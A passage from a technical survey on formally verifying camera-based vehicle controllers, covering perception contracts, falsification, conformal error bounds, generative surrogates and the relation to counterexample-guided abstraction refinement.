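3. Refit. A clustering algorithm groups the states and reports from all the unsafe runs found so far. The new contract draws the smallest box around the states in each cluster and fits a linear lower and upper bound to the reports inside it. Outside the boxes, it still assumes perfect perception.

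The loop gives up if the search finds no safe settings or if refitting leaves the contract unchanged.

Perceptor starts with a loose contract and removes reports, whereas this loop starts with the tightest contract and adds them. It also keeps every starting state and environment in the claim, so the controller has to change until it can cope with the errors.

In the first study, a simulated car starts up to 0.4 metres from the lane centre and has to stay within one metre of it. A compass, a map and GPS give its heading $\theta$ accurately, but the offset estimate $\hat d$ comes from a camera. The steering command is $p_1\theta + p_2\hat d$, and the loop chooses the gains $p_1$ and $p_2$, starting from $-0.5$ and $-0.8$. With these initial gains, the falsifier found unsafe runs that had not appeared in uniformly random simulations. In data from 11 such runs, the offset estimate was good near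 the centre and unpredictable elsewhere.

The final gains were $-3.93$ and $-0.63$, which make the car rely mostly on its heading. With these gains, a one-metre error in the offset shifts the heading at which the car stops turning by 0.16 radians (9 degrees), compared with 1.6 radians for the first pair. According to a poster by Ghosh, Ravanbakhsh and Seshia with the same title as the paper, these gains succeeded in the fifth round.

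In the second study, a car has to stop before some traffic cones, but not so abruptly that the car behind hits it. A neural network detects the cones and estimates their distance. The controller acts on the estimate only when it is below a threshold, and until then slows to a moderate speed. The threshold was initially 25 metres, but the network sometimes estimated a shorter distance when the cones were much further away, so the car braked too early and the car behind hit it.

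In the few unsafe runs left after the second round, a broken-down vehicle at the scene was close in colour to the cones. In the third round the threshold fell to 16.5 metres and the falsifier found no more failures. DaRePC might have removed those colours from the claim, but this loop kept them and made the controller more cautious for every colour. The contract's vehicle model does not include the car behind. Only the simulator does, so only the falsifier could test that part of the requirement.

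### When the falsifier finds nothing

The loop ends successfully when the falsifier finds no unsafe run within a fixed number of attempts, which Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge is no guarantee. The design step relies on the same falsification engine, so correctness is not proved either. An engineer could prove it by computing reachable sets for the final controller and contract. Conformance is harder to guarantee, because any error outside the boxes, however small, violates the contract.

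If 300 independent random runs are all safe, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 runs fail. This calculation does not apply to Bayesian optimisation, because each run depends on the earlier ones. Bayesian optimisation is often better than random sampling at finding failures, but the result is harder to interpret when it finds none.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, look for the rare failures that simulation tends to miss. For an aircraft that taxis by camera, they placed about a million grid points over the possible positions and headings, rendered the image at each one and recorded the controller's response. From these responses they computed which starting states lead off the runway. The failures that did not occur with perfect perception were mostly near the runway's edges,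 where the camera's view included little of the runway when the aircraft pointed away from the centre. The computed set is an approximation because nothing bounds the network's behaviour between grid points. Each computation also covers only one environment.

### Tracing failed runs to their cause

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, applied VerifAI to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centre line in the first ten seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. Of more than 4,000 random runs, 55.2 per cent met this requirement and 9.1 per cent left the runway.

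The researchers repeated the failed runs with the controller given the true position and heading, and every run met the requirement. The network was therefore responsible for all the failures. It did badly in the early morning, at a runway intersection and, more surprisingly, on clear afternoons. The aircraft's own shadow, which nobody had listed as an environment parameter, moves across the picture after noon. The erratic afternoon results disappeared once the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator.

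They then retrained the observer's network. Training on a new set of varied images raised the success rate to 82 per cent, and a set with extra images from the intersection and the start of the runway raised it to 86. Adding failures to an existing training set worked less well. Enlarging the set by a fifth with ordinary images gave 85 per cent, while images drawn from the conditions that cause failures gave 82 and images of the intersection gave 73. Retraining on known failures can evidently make a network worse elsewhere, so the next round has to repeat the whole search, not just retest the old counterexamples.

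Simulated failures matter only if they also happen on the road. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) repeated seven simulated cases on a test track, using a real car and a pedestrian dummy that hesitated while crossing. The cases that were unsafe in simulation were unsafe in 5 of 8 track runs, including one collision, and those that were safe in simulation were safe in 14 of 15. The collision followed a failure to detect the pedestrian, but the researchers traced the other five unsafe runs to errors in prediction or planning, which no perception contract would fix.

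Eight people needed half a day to set up the track and another half-day to do about 25 runs. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds where they diverged most. Fremont and colleagues conclude that the simulator was not accurate enough to derive guarantees for the real car.

### Replacing the camera with a generative network

A simulator produces one image at a time, so a verifier cannot use it to reason about every image that might occur, but it can use a small neural network that generates the images. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to generate the runway image for any given position and heading. Two further inputs, called latent variables, account for differences between images taken in the same state. The generator and the perception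 network form a single network with four inputs, which existing tools can analyse.

A surrogate of this kind defines a perception contract. With $g$ for the generator, $h$ for the perception network and $Z$ for the permitted values of the latent variables, the contract is

$$M(x) = \{\, h(g(x, z)) : z \in Z \,\}.$$

Proving that the loop is safe with the surrogate establishes correctness for the contract the surrogate defines. Conformance depends on whether the surrogate is faithful enough. Katz and colleagues divided the states into 16,384 cells and proved that an aircraft starting on the runway with a small heading error stays on it. They had first narrowed the range of each latent variable from $\pm 1$ to $\pm 0.8$, because the generator often drew odd images near the ends of the range. Narrowing the range tightens the contract by removing the reports that the excluded images would produce,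 which is legitimate only if those images never occur.

Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, then studied a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle. They divided distances up to 60 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second into 10,000 cells. Their method bounds the next states and rounds the bounds outwards to whole cells. With rounding after every 0.05-second time step, it verified no cells, because the car moves so little in one step that rounding made even a nearly stationary car appear to reach the obstacle. Rounding after every third step verified 2,669 cells. Simulations found failures in another 3,463, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided.

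Halving the control frequency made the system easier to verify, cutting the share of undecided cells from 38.7 to 7.4 per cent. It also made braking slightly worse, with slightly more cells unsafe.

### The 2026 refinement procedure

Akinwande and colleagues decided every cell of this benchmark. Their procedure takes one cell at a time and applies cheap analyses before expensive ones.

The procedure starts with falsification. It samples 5,000 combinations of starting state and latent values in the cell, simulates each with the surrogate, and recomputes any crash in higher-precision arithmetic. If it confirms at least one crash, it marks the whole cell as unsafe, even if other starting states in the cell are safe.

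Forward analysis then bounds the images the surrogate can generate, the braking commands that can follow, and the resulting distances and speeds, for up to 238 steps. The cell passes if these bounds show that the car must stop before reaching the obstacle. If the bounds are too loose, the procedure tunes them and divides the cell into smaller parts, all of which must pass. The limit was 36 parts for most cells and 144 for three cells of the greyscale version.

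Symbolic analysis is then applied to any parts still undecided, treating several steps as a single calculation so that errors do not build up between them. If parts remain undecided after that, backward analysis starts from the crash and over-approximates the set of states that could lead to it in the time remaining. If the forward bounds at some intermediate step lie entirely outside this set, the car cannot crash.

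| | Greyscale images, GAN | Colour images, world model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe cells found by falsification | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Verified by forward analysis | 2,208 | 305 |
| Verified after tuning and splitting | 551 | 156 |
| Verified by symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Verified by backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |
| GPU-hours | 1,043 | 550 |

The cells that Cai and colleagues had already verified took less than 10 of the 1,043 GPU-hours, and almost all the rest went to cells they had left undecided.

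Perception errors cause few of the failures in the unsafe cells, which make up 35 per cent of the state space. According to the benchmark's deceleration figures, a car starting in about 32 per cent of the state space cannot stop in time even if it brakes fully from the first moment. A check with perfect perception would identify the cells where failure is unavoidable, and a better network could help only in the few remaining unsafe cells.

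The colour version uses a new surrogate, a stochastic world model with only 28,591 parameters. Its single latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0 to 90 degrees, so readers can tell which conditions the result covers, whereas a GAN's latent variables have no such meaning. Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells, and they estimate that finishing the analysis would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours.

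They also replaced the benchmark's perception network with a convolutional one, because verifiers handle the original's attention layers poorly. In a test limited to 10 GPU-hours, they verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with an attention network of the original size. But the attention network's average distance error was 0.17 metres, and the convolutional network's was 0.38 metres.

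### What the surrogate has to get right

The verdict carries over to a real car only if the distance the perception network estimates from each real image is one it could also estimate from a generated image of the same state. The two images need not match pixel by pixel.

The complete greyscale result is weak on this point. It uses the older GAN, which scores 0.449 for structural similarity to held-out simulator images (1 means identical), compared with 0.823 for the colour world model. Cai and colleagues also list the GAN's four latent variables as standard normal, but the verification allows only values within 0.01 of zero. A random draw would put all four in that range about four times in a billion, so the proof covers very little of the variation that the generator was meant to supply.

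The world model's range is more meaningful, and the proof allows the sun's altitude to change at every step, which is stricter than reality requires. But the model has no latent variable for rain, a dirty lens or an unfamiliar vehicle, and its training images come from one simulated town.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, train a surrogate to reproduce the controller's actions as well as the image. They test it by running the closed loop from the same starting states with simulator images and with generated ones. On a braking task, the two paths differed on average by 4.45 per cent of the state range, compared with 5.26 per cent for a GAN. On three simpler tasks, the difference was below 1 per cent. These are averages over 20 starts, while a proof needs a bound on the worst case. The surrogate also has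 no latent variables and generates only one image per state, so its contract permits only one report per state and needs an added margin before any real observer could conform.

A more direct test would run the perception network on held-out camera images and count how many of its estimates fall inside $M(x)$. This would give a conformance rate like the one Li and colleagues measured for DaRePC. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* similarly treats validation in the deployment environment as a separate task after the safety proof.

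### Whole runs and single steps

Full simulator runs take a lot of computation. The first 4,000 TaxiNet runs amount to more than 33 hours of simulated taxiing. Runs on a surrogate take far less. Akinwande and colleagues draw 5,000 samples in each of 10,000 cells, for up to 50 million runs, and still describe falsification as the least computationally demanding part of their procedure. But a crash on the surrogate may depend on an image that the camera would never produce.

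A solver can prove that no single bad step exists, but a step it returns may start from a state the vehicle never reaches or involve a report the observer never makes. A simulated run contains only states and reports that occurred in the simulator. It is harder to learn from, though, because it contains many state-report pairs, most of which may be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues fit their contract to all the pairs in an unsafe run, which can make the controller guard against errors that did no damage.

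An engineer who has an invariant can use it to find the damaging steps in a run. If a run starts inside the invariant and ends in a violation, it must leave the invariant at some step. Checking each pair in the run against the vehicle model should identify that step, which is a single-step counterexample that the observer produced. If every pair passes and the run still leaves the invariant, the vehicle model is wrong, and tightening the contract will not help.

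## Partitioning the state space to keep reachable sets small

An engineer can also tighten a contract before any check fails. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, from February 2025, does this by setting a separate error bound for each region of the state space. An optimiser places the boundaries between regions using recorded runs, but uses neither counterexamples nor the safety requirement. In December 2025, Geng and colleagues extended their method to regions in several dimensions and tested it on a model racing car.

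With $m^*(x)$ for the correct report in state $x$ and $\eta_i$ for the error bound in region $S_i$, the contract is

$$M(x) = \{\, y : \|y - m^*(x)\| \le \eta_i \,\} \quad \text{for } x \in S_i.$$

Each permitted set is centred on the correct report, so a constant bias in the observer makes the set wider. DaRePC's regression would shift the centre instead.

### Conformal prediction in a small case

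Suppose an engineer records the largest perception error in each of 19 runs of a car. In a twentieth run under the same conditions, the largest error is equally likely to take any rank among the 20, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest recorded error. If that recorded error is 0.4 metres, then 0.4 metres is a 90 per cent bound on the error in the new run.

For $n$ runs and a permitted failure probability $\alpha$, the bound is the $k$th smallest error, where $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that this works for any network and any error distribution, provided the new case comes from the same distribution as the recorded ones.

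A stricter bound needs more data. With 19 runs, the 95 per cent bound is the largest recorded error. The 96 per cent bound is infinite, because $k$ is 20 and there are only 19 recorded errors.

The engineer has to count whole runs, since successive images in a run are not independent.

### From regions to a guarantee for the whole run

1. Record. Run the closed loop many times from random starting states, with the actual controller and observer, and save the true state and the report at every step.
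2. Divide. Split the state space into $M$ regions.
3. Score. For each run and each region it visits, find the largest perception error the observer made there.
4. Bound. In each region, apply the conformal rule to these scores with a failure probability $\alpha_i$. The result is $\eta_i$.
5. Check. Compute reachable sets for an adversary who can choose any error up to $\eta_i$ while the state is in region $i$.

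The probabilities $\alpha_i$ must add up to the total failure probability $\alpha$. A run violates the contract only if its error exceeds the bound in at least one region, which by a union bound has probability at most $\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_M$. So with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every report in the run lies inside the contract and the state stays inside the reachable sets. DaRePC's conformance rate, in contrast, is computed over individual reports, not whole runs.

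The data come from closed-loop runs, so the method needs no images from states the car never visits. But the guarantee holds only for the controller, distribution of starting states and conditions used in those runs.

Adding regions keeps large errors in one place from widening the bound everywhere else, but it also gives each region a smaller share of the failure probability. The February method divides $\alpha$ equally among the regions. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 1,500 runs, the bound is the 75th largest score if there is only one region. If there are seven regions and every run visits all of them, each region's bound is its 10th largest score. With this seven-way split, a region visited by fewer than 139 runs has no finite bound, and smaller regions tend to get fewer visits.

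The same problem is worse when a run is divided by time. A separate bound for each of 90 time steps would need at least 1,799 runs. Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* by multiplying the error at each step by a weight and using the largest product as the run's only score. One quantile then covers the whole run, and dividing it by each weight gives the bound for that step. They choose the weights by optimisation on separate runs.

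Both 2025 studies use this method as their baseline. Its weakness is that difficult images may appear at different time steps in different runs. If one car reaches a blurry stretch of road five steps later than another, the bound has to be wide for all the steps in between.

### Where to put the boundaries

The one-dimensional car from earlier shows why the position of a boundary matters. With glare up to 0.5, the error is at most $0.2 + 0.6|x|$. A single bound for the whole lane would be 0.8 metres, and a car starting in the centre could drift almost that far. Placing a boundary half a metre either side of the centre reduces the inner bound to 0.5 metres. The worst offset then approaches half a metre without crossing the boundary, which is as good as the exact contract.

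A boundary at 0.4 metres does not help. The inner bound is tighter, at 0.44 metres, but the car can still cross the boundary on the fourth step. The 0.8-metre outer bound then applies, and the car can drift as far as before.

To choose the boundaries, Geng and colleagues minimise a loss:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\, \eta_i \sum_{x_{j,t} \in S_i} \gamma^t,$$

where $x_{j,t}$ is the state of run $j$ at step $t$, $w_i$ is the number of recorded states in region $i$, and $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. A wide bound costs more in a region that the runs visit often. It also costs more if they visit early, since an early error has more time to grow in the reachability computation. The decay is steep. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state at step 22 counts about a tenth as much as the starting state, and states in the second half of a 90-step run count for less than 1 per cent.

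The regions are boxes, and a genetic algorithm searches for the best cuts. It starts with 1,000 random candidates, each a list of cut positions and failure probabilities. In every generation it keeps the better half and replaces the rest by combining and randomly altering the survivors. Over 100 generations it tries about 50,000 new candidates, which is feasible because computing the loss requires only the recorded errors.

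The search uses a loss based on rules of thumb about what makes reachable sets grow, because computing the sets themselves for every candidate would take far too long. In the December study, one reachability computation took between 48 and 336 hours. The verification tool (Verisig) therefore runs only after the regions and bounds are final.

The runs used to choose the regions also have to be separate from those used to set the bounds. Otherwise the algorithm could fit the regions to the errors in those particular runs, and the bounds would be too low for new runs.

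### Mountain car

In this valley-climbing benchmark, a network estimates the car's position from an image, and the controller receives the true velocity. The researchers trained the network on images with different contrast levels, then blurred the images during the recorded runs. This made the network's errors much larger at some positions than at others. The bounds account for the blur because the calibration runs include it.

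They recorded 4,000 runs and set aside half for testing. They used 500 of the remaining runs to choose the regions and the other 1,500 to set the bounds, with a target of 95 per cent. The table gives the size of the largest reachable set over 90 steps in the February study.

| Regions | Equal regions | Optimised regions | Average time for optimised regions (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.939 | – | – |
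| 2 | 0.883 | 0.456 | 2,405 |
| 3 | 0.406 | 0.203 | 2,084 |
| 4 | 0.230 | 0.168 | 2,261 |
| 5 | 0.520 | 0.163 | 2,729 |
| 6 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 3,323 |
| 7 | 0.203 | 0.115 | 5,249 |

The time-based baseline gave 0.225 in 1,044 seconds. Three optimised regions were enough to beat it, while seven were needed when the regions were equal. Five equal regions did much worse than four, presumably because their boundaries fell in worse places. The time decay in the loss also helped. Without it, seven regions gave 0.145 and took almost twice as long.

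Extra regions slow the check because a reachable set that straddles a boundary splits into branches that have to be followed separately. These branches multiply over time, but many lie inside others. With seven regions, deleting the redundant branches cut the average checking time from 11,605 to 5,249 seconds without enlarging the largest set.

The February baseline used 100 runs to choose its weights. When Geng and colleagues used 200, its largest reachable set shrank from 0.225 to 0.177. Splitting the state space into three regions no longer beat the baseline, but splitting it into four did. With seven regions, the total size of the sets over all steps was 4.36, about a fifth less than the best baseline's 5.51. The computation took 256 hours instead of 48. Of the test runs, 95.2 per cent stayed within the regional bounds and 94.2 per cent within the baseline's.

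The guarantee needs care here. The recorded runs started between −0.55 and −0.45, but the reachable sets in the February table cover only starts between −0.51 and −0.49. The 95 per cent is an average over the full range. If all the failures came from the middle fifth, up to a quarter of the runs starting there could violate the bounds. A 95 per cent claim for the narrower range would need calibration runs that start within it. (The researchers also computed reachable sets for the full range with their best partition.)

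### A model racing car

The second test used a simulated one-tenth-scale car that steers round a corner using lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. Most of the perception errors occur near the corner, so the optimiser divided the track by position in two dimensions. The controller always steers 15 degrees left or right, depending on the sign of the estimated error. When the sign is uncertain, the reachability computation has to follow both steering directions.

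The gain was much smaller than on mountain car. The best partition, with nine regions, gave a total reachable area of 2.456 square metres, about half a per cent less than the best baseline's 2.469. The proven distance from the walls improved a little more, from at most 20.0 centimetres with the baselines to 20.95 with this partition.

This partition let the optimiser divide the failure probability unequally among regions. A larger share helps most in a region where a few runs have very large errors, because the bound can then exclude those runs. With the same number of cuts and equal shares, the area was 2.498 square metres, slightly worse than the baseline. On mountain car with seven regions, unequal shares made almost no difference.

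The nine-region bounds held in 97.5 per cent of test runs, more than the 95 per cent required. Geng and colleagues attribute the excess to the union bound, which adds the regions' failure probabilities even though one bad run may exceed several bounds. They suggest adapting the weighting method of Cleaveland and colleagues to regions, which would avoid the union bound and might tighten the sets further.

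To keep the number of branches manageable, the tool merges similar ones into a larger set that contains them all. A limit of 25 branches per step cut the proven distance from the walls to 9 centimetres. With a limit of 100, the distance was 20.95 centimetres and the computation took 109 hours. With a limit of 500, the computation took 336 hours and the total area fell by 6 per cent, but the distance stayed the same. The car comes closest to the wall just after the corner, before most of the branching happens. A limit of 100 is therefore enough for someone who only wants to know whether the car hits the wall.

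### What the search gains and loses without counterexamples

The optimiser receives no information about which reports are dangerous, so it cannot remove real reports from the contract just to make a proof succeed. The failure probability is also fixed before the reachability check begins. The method doesn't need an invariant or a solver that can find unsafe reports.

But the loss favours tight bounds in the places where the car spends the most time, and these may not be the most dangerous ones. On the racing track, a loose bound on an open stretch may do no harm, while a slightly loose one just before the corner could make the proof fail. If the final reachable set touches the wall, the method doesn't specify what to do next. As in other reachability checks, the overlap doesn't show what caused it.

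Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, use the safety requirement to choose the regions. A robot in their system must keep the robot ahead of it in its camera's view. They define three regions by distance from the limits of safe operation and permit a failure probability of 0.01 in the region nearest the limits, 0.10 in the next and 0.45 in the safest. The controller uses the resulting bounds as safety margins. It succeeded in 95 of 100 simulated trials, and in 73 when it used the strict bound everywhere, which often left it with no permitted command.

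The formal guarantee for the same system is only 44 per cent, because the three failure probabilities add up to 0.56. The calculation counts every error beyond its bound as a safety failure, although such errors are mostly harmless far from the limits. Allocating the failure probability by danger can therefore produce a better controller but a much weaker formal guarantee.

The safety requirement can also guide the reachability computation while the perception bounds stay fixed. *Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) uses fast, loose approximations until a reachable set touches an obstacle, then recomputes that set by analysing several steps together. For a ground robot over 52 steps, this took 9.3 seconds, compared with 540 seconds for dividing the starting states evenly. The controller receives the true state, so the test did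 not involve perception errors. A similar recomputation would still be a sensible first response to a failed check on a conformal contract, since it needs no new data.

If the reachable set still touches the wall, an engineer could add a boundary near where it first does so. The new regions would depend on the runs used to compute the old bounds, so the new bounds would need fresh runs. At 95 per cent, with the remaining 5 per cent split into seven equal shares, each round would need at least 139 new visits to every region.

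## Real and spurious counterexamples, and the relation to abstraction refinement

When a check fails, the engineer must determine whether the real observer could produce the counterexample. If it could, tightening the contract hides a real failure, and if it couldn't, dropping an environment needlessly narrows the safety claim. Hardware verification has an established procedure for a similar decision, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), and the perception loops use parts of it.

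### Refining an abstraction

A chip has too many states for a tool to check one by one. In *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues merged the states into groups and checked the much smaller system of groups. One group leads to another if some state in the first leads to a state in the second. Every path through the real states then has a matching path through the groups, so if all paths through the groups are safe, the chip is safe too. But the chip can be safe even if some path through the groups is unsafe, because merging can create paths that the chip doesn't have.

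Their smallest example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. Suppose we merge green and yellow into a single state, "go". Green leads to yellow, so "go" leads to itself, and the merged light can stay on "go" forever. A checker that tests whether the light always turns red again will return this endless path as a counterexample. The counterexample is spurious because the real light always goes from yellow to red.

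The algorithm detects such cases by checking whether real states can follow the counterexample. In a second example, 12 states form four groups of three, and the checker returns a path through all four groups. The real system can start in states 1, 2 and 3 and go on to 4, 5 and 6, but from there it reaches only state 9 in the third group, and 9 does not lead to the fourth. The path looked possible because state 7, also in the third group, does lead there. The algorithm splits the third group to separate 7 from 9, and the checker runs again. If real states can follow the path to its end, the counterexample is real, and the procedure reports it and stops.

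Clarke and colleagues tried counterexample-guided abstraction refinement on a Fujitsu multimedia processor that two other model checkers had failed to verify. After three refinements, their tool found a previously unknown bug.

### Synthesis from counterexamples

Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) searches for something that satisfies a given specification. A learner proposes a candidate, a verifier returns a case where the candidate fails, and the learner proposes another candidate that handles every case returned so far.

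Suppose we want a gain $k$ for the update $x' = x - k\,y$ that keeps the one-dimensional car within one metre of the centre when glare is at most 0.5. The learner first proposes $k = 1.5$. The verifier returns the counterexample $x = 1$, $y = 1.8$, which would send the car to $-1.7$. Any gain from 0 to 1.11 keeps the car within one metre in this case. The learner then proposes $k = 1$, and the verifier finds no failure because the car's next offset is at most 0.8 metres.

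The specification lists the errors that the gain must withstand, and the first candidate did not withstand one of them, so there is no need to check whether the counterexample was spurious.

The two methods can work together. *Existence and Synthesis of Multi-Resolution Approximate Bisimulations for Continuous-State Dynamical Systems* (Coppola, Schnitzer and colleagues, 2025) uses CEGIS to build an abstraction whose error bound varies with the state. In one example, the system's state doubles at every step, and the accuracy requirement is strict near 1 and looser towards 16. The varying bound needs 8 abstract states, compared with 32 for a uniform bound. A solver can compare each candidate with the system itself because the system's equations are known, but a perception loop has no such equations for the camera.

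### The perception loop in these terms

In CEGAR terms, the contract is the abstraction and the observer is the concrete system.

| CEGAR | Perception loop |
|---|---|
| Real states and transitions | Closed loop with the real observer |
| Groups of states | Closed loop with the contract |
| Every real path has a matching path | Conformance |
| Model checking the groups | Correctness check |
| Following the path with real states | Running the observer on images of the state |
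| Splitting a group | Tightening the contract |

In CEGIS terms, the contract is the candidate and correctness is the specification. This specification does not include conformance unless someone adds it. For the one-dimensional car, a contract that permits only the correct report would pass in the first round, but we would learn nothing from it about the real observer. Perceptor avoids this by requiring each candidate to permit the safe reports found in the training data, but those examples represent only the images that someone has collected.

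### Can the observer make this report?

Suppose the checker returns a state $x$ and a permitted report $y$. The engineer should first confirm that the pair breaks the requirement in the vehicle model, then check whether any environment covered by the claim makes the observer report $y$ in $x$.

Searching for every dangerous report at once is more efficient. Let $U(x)$ be the set of reports that lead from $x$ to a violation. We then check whether some claimed environment $e$ gives $o(x, e) \in U(x)$. For the one-dimensional car at $x = 1$, the solver returned $-0.4$, but every negative report moves the car out of its lane. If we draw the glare and the position of the error at random, about one report in 38 is negative, while only about one in 2,700 lies within 5 centimetres of $-0.4$. A search for the solver's exact value would therefore probably miss a failure that a search for any negative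 report would easily find.

There are three possible answers.

- **Yes.** One image is enough. Every conformant contract has to permit an unsafe report in $x$, so tightening cannot produce a valid proof. The engineer can narrow the claim, change the controller or improve the perception module. If the check used an invariant and the vehicle never reaches $x$, a different invariant may also work.
- **No.** The counterexample is spurious. The engineer can remove the unsafe reports from $M(x)$ without breaking conformance.
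- **Unknown.** The engineer has tried many environments and found no unsafe report, but cannot rule one out.

It is rarely possible to prove that perception cannot produce a given report in a given state. If a safety claim covered only the six combinations of road and light in Perceptor's lane-keeping images, and nothing else affected the picture, six images would settle the question for one state. Once the light can vary continuously, no finite number of images is enough. A network verifier can sometimes prove that a generative surrogate never leads to the report, but that does not guarantee the same for the camera.

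Random samples can still limit how often an unsafe report occurs in $x$, but the correctness proof needs the rate to be zero.

If the search finds nothing, the engineer can justify either tightening the contract and recording the removed reports as an assumption for later testing, or treating the counterexample as real and narrowing the claim. Wrongly tightening the contract produces a proof that does not apply to the vehicle, while wrongly narrowing the claim makes it smaller than necessary.

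### Real reports in an impossible run

A counterexample that spans several steps needs a further test, because every report in it can be real even though the run is impossible.

Suppose the one-dimensional car can drive in two kinds of light. In light A, the observer always places the car 0.8 metres too far left. In light B, the observer is correct up to half a metre from the centre, but beyond that it places the car a metre away on the opposite side. A car that starts in the centre is safe in either light, because in A it drifts right but never gets past 0.8 metres, and in B it stays in the centre.

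A contract that covers both lights fails. The adversary uses light A for two steps, which moves the car to 0.4 and then 0.6 metres. It then switches to light B, the observer reports $-1$, and the car moves to 1.1 metres. Each report occurs in one of the lights, so the contract can't exclude any of them. But this run can't happen if the light stays the same during a drive.

The remedy is to fit one contract for A and another for B and check them separately. This resembles splitting a group in CEGAR, because the claim still covers both lights. The claim must state, however, that the light does not change during the run. DaRePC splits the starting states in this way, but it can only keep or drop environments.

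### When the controller has to change

With full glare, the one-dimensional car has a real counterexample. The earlier repair allowed a valid proof by excluding the strongest glare. Changing the controller instead can keep every starting position and every level of glare in the analysis.

At either edge of the lane, the observer can report anything between $-0.4$ and $0.4$. Such a report doesn't show which edge the car is at, so the only response safe at both is not to move. A report above $0.4$ is possible only if the car is to the right of the centre, and one below $-0.4$ only if it is to the left. The controller can therefore ignore reports within 0.4 metres of zero and otherwise move the car by half the reported offset, as before. With this change, a car that starts within one metre of the centre stays within one metre of it in any glare.

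The new controller performs worse in good light, because it no longer corrects small offsets. In bad light, the car may stay at the edge of the lane until the glare ends. A real car also drifts when nobody steers it, so its controller would need a better response than not steering. But the example shows why a real counterexample doesn't always require a narrower claim.

### Where the analogy fails

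The chip model in CEGAR is finite and known, so the algorithm can trace any counterexample to its end and always determine whether it is real or spurious. Nobody has a comparable model of the scene in front of a camera, so running the observer can prove that a counterexample is real but almost never that it is spurious.

CEGAR also computes its abstraction from the design itself, so every refinement still covers all real behaviour. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues explain in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking* (2003) that such an over-approximation can raise false alarms but cannot miss a failure. An under-approximation, which leaves out some real behaviour and adds none, can miss failures, but any failure it shows is real. A contract fitted to data may be neither, since it can leave out some real reports and permit others that the observer never makes.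 Checking a system with such a contract can therefore both miss real failures and raise false alarms.

CEGAR and perception loops can also differ in what they do after a real counterexample. CEGAR keeps the design and property fixed, and ends with either a proof of that property or a real violation. A perception loop that drops environments or starting states continues after a real failure and proves a weaker theorem. It may start with the claim "safe from every state in $X_0$ in every environment in $E$" and end by proving it only for a much smaller $E$. The loop's final check then succeeds without establishing the original claim, so judging the result requires comparing the final claim with the original.

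Splitting the starting states and tightening the bounds in the reachability computation do not weaken the theorem, so an engineer should try both before narrowing its claim.

### How the published loops treat an untested counterexample

Most published loops don't run the observer on a counterexample before responding to it, so each has a built-in way of handling counterexamples not yet known to be real or spurious.

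| Loop | Response to a failed check | Untested counterexample | Effect on the claim | Closest method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptor (Astorga and colleagues) | Removes the report from the contract | Treated as spurious | None, but conformance may fail | CEGIS |
| DaRePC (Li and colleagues) | Splits starting states and drops environments | Treated as real | Fewer environments | CEGAR for the splits only |
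| Controller redesign (Ghosh and colleagues) | Adds reports to the contract and changes the controller | Cannot arise, since each one is a simulator run | None | CEGIS |
| Surrogate verification (Akinwande and colleagues) | Tightens bounds and splits cells | Tested on the surrogate | Excludes cells with a confirmed crash | CEGAR on the surrogate |

Perceptor's approach is reasonable in the early rounds, when the contract is so loose that most counterexamples are far from anything the observer would output, but it becomes risky as the contract gets closer to the data. In the unsafe regions it is wrong, because some of the observer's outputs on the training images already break the invariant.

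DaRePC can make the opposite mistake by dropping an environment when the only problem was the contract's shape or a coarse reachable set. DaReLPC has no splitting step, so it narrows the claim without refining an abstraction.

Ghosh and colleagues do not need to separate real counterexamples from spurious ones, because every counterexample they use is real in the simulator. They state that they do not aim for a guaranteed over-approximation. Their contract grows, whereas the abstraction in CEGAR starts large and shrinks.

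The surrogate procedure is closest to CEGAR because the surrogate is a known network. The tool can check a suspected crash by running it on the surrogate, and can also prove that the surrogate allows no crash.

### Assumptions built without the perception module

An older line of work splits the proof in the same place but uses no perception data. In assume-guarantee reasoning, a tool proves that one component is safe under an assumption $A$ about the other, and then that the other satisfies $A$:

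$$\frac{\langle A \rangle\, M_1\, \langle P \rangle \qquad \langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_2\, \langle A \rangle}{\langle \text{true} \rangle\, M_1 \parallel M_2\, \langle P \rangle}$$

Here $M_1$ is the controller and the vehicle, $M_2$ is the camera and the perception network, $P$ is the safety property, and $A$ is the contract. The two statements above the line correspond to correctness and conformance.

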